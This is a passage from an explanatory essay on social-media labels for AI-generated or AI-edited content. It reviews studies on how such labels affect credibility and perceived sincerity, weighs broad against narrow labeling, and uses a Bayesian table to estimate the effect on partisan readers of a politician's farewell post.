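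AI labels may work differently from "false" labels, which suggest that somebody checked the facts and might lead readers to assume that unlabeled stories passed the check. Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in ratings of unlabeled headlines in either experiment. In the second, the estimated increase was 0.04 points on a six-point scale, and the true increase was unlikely to be more than 0.11 points, or about 2% of the scale's range. Readers may still assume that an unlabeled photo is authentic, which the headline study did not test. They would often be wrong, because the platforms in Indicator's audits missed many AI images.

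Unlabeled posts can also make a labeled one look worse. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written by either people or AI. Attributing a profile to AI reduced trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. X is closer to that mixed condition, because a labeled post there usually appears among many unlabeled ones.

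Anat Perry, one of the researchers on the empathy studies, warned in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may begin to seem insincere as people come to assume that AI writes all of them. Zhu and Molnar's participants did not yet assume this.

### How broadly platforms should label

Supporters of broad labeling want platforms to disclose even minor AI use. A small edit, such as a change to a person's expression, can matter a great deal, and software can't reliably identify which edits are important. A label that covers only how something was made also spares the platform from ruling on whether it is misleading. Large majorities in Altay and Gilardi's first study wanted labels on AI-generated content, and participants in the second favored labels for most uses of AI, though less strongly than for wholly AI-written articles.

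The main objection to broad labels is that they discredit authentic material. Readers found human-written headlines less credible when they carried an AI label, and tended to assume AI had done everything. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* warns that people may confuse whether an image is authentic with whether the accompanying information is true. Schilke and Reimann add that disclosure rules can punish honest people and encourage others to hide their AI use. Critics would rather reserve prominent labels for content that could mislead people. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* argues that labels should signal whether a change matters to the audience rather than just describe a technical edit.

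Supporters of labeling can reply that the problem is vague wording, since the label did no measurable harm when readers learned that AI had only improved an article's style. A narrower policy would also give platforms more power to decide which edits the public hears about, and the penalty may fade as people get used to AI.

Critics can answer that a platform would have to put the explanation in the label itself, since Meta's figures suggest that hardly anyone opens a label to read the details. Frequent AI users still think less of senders who disclose using AI, so familiarity doesn't seem to be solving the problem quickly either.

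The evidence supports broad disclosure only if the label briefly states what AI did. From "Background edited with AI", readers would learn about a small change without being led to doubt the whole post. "Made with AI" under a long statement and two photos is much less informative and gives them more reason for doubt. A platform that can't identify the edit has a weaker case for a prominent label, particularly on a harmless personal post.

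### When readers already know the author

Most of these experiments used strangers or invented characters, and Schilke and Reimann say it is an open question whether their findings apply to established relationships. Gallegos and colleagues found no difference between the parties in how people responded to the labels, but they deliberately chose policies on which few people had strong opinions, so their result is weak evidence of how readers would respond to a post by Trump's spokesperson. Wittenberg and colleagues did not measure what people thought of the person who posted the image.

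A simple calculation shows why strong views could matter. Suppose a heartfelt farewell is three times as likely to come from a sincere person as from an insincere one, roughly what an average score of 0.75 for John's apology would imply. Suppose also that the label removes all of its value as evidence. Readers who update their opinions consistently would then end up here:

| Reader's initial belief that the author is sincere | After the message without a label | After the message with a label | Loss from the label |
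|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (supporter) | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 50% (undecided) | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 5% (opponent) | 14% | 5% | 9 points |

The label matters most to undecided readers, because the opinions of supporters and opponents hardly depend on the message. Real partisans' opinions may be less fixed, however. Opponents could treat the label as further proof of dishonesty, while supporters could dismiss it as a mistake or as bias by X. The label would then push the two groups further apart, even if its average effect were small.

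People may also hold officials to a different standard. Readers who assume that an aide drafted a routine statement might not mind AI help with it, but they may expect a mother to write about her children in her own words.

The hostile replies to Leavitt's post don't show how readers in general responded to the label. People choose whether to reply, and those who already disliked her had more reason to mock the label. A news article that collects the harshest replies skews the sample further. There appears to have been no poll or experiment on her farewell. Researchers could test the label's effect by showing the post to a representative sample of Republicans, Democrats and independents, choosing at random who sees the label, and asking how sincere Leavitt seemed and what they thought AI had done.
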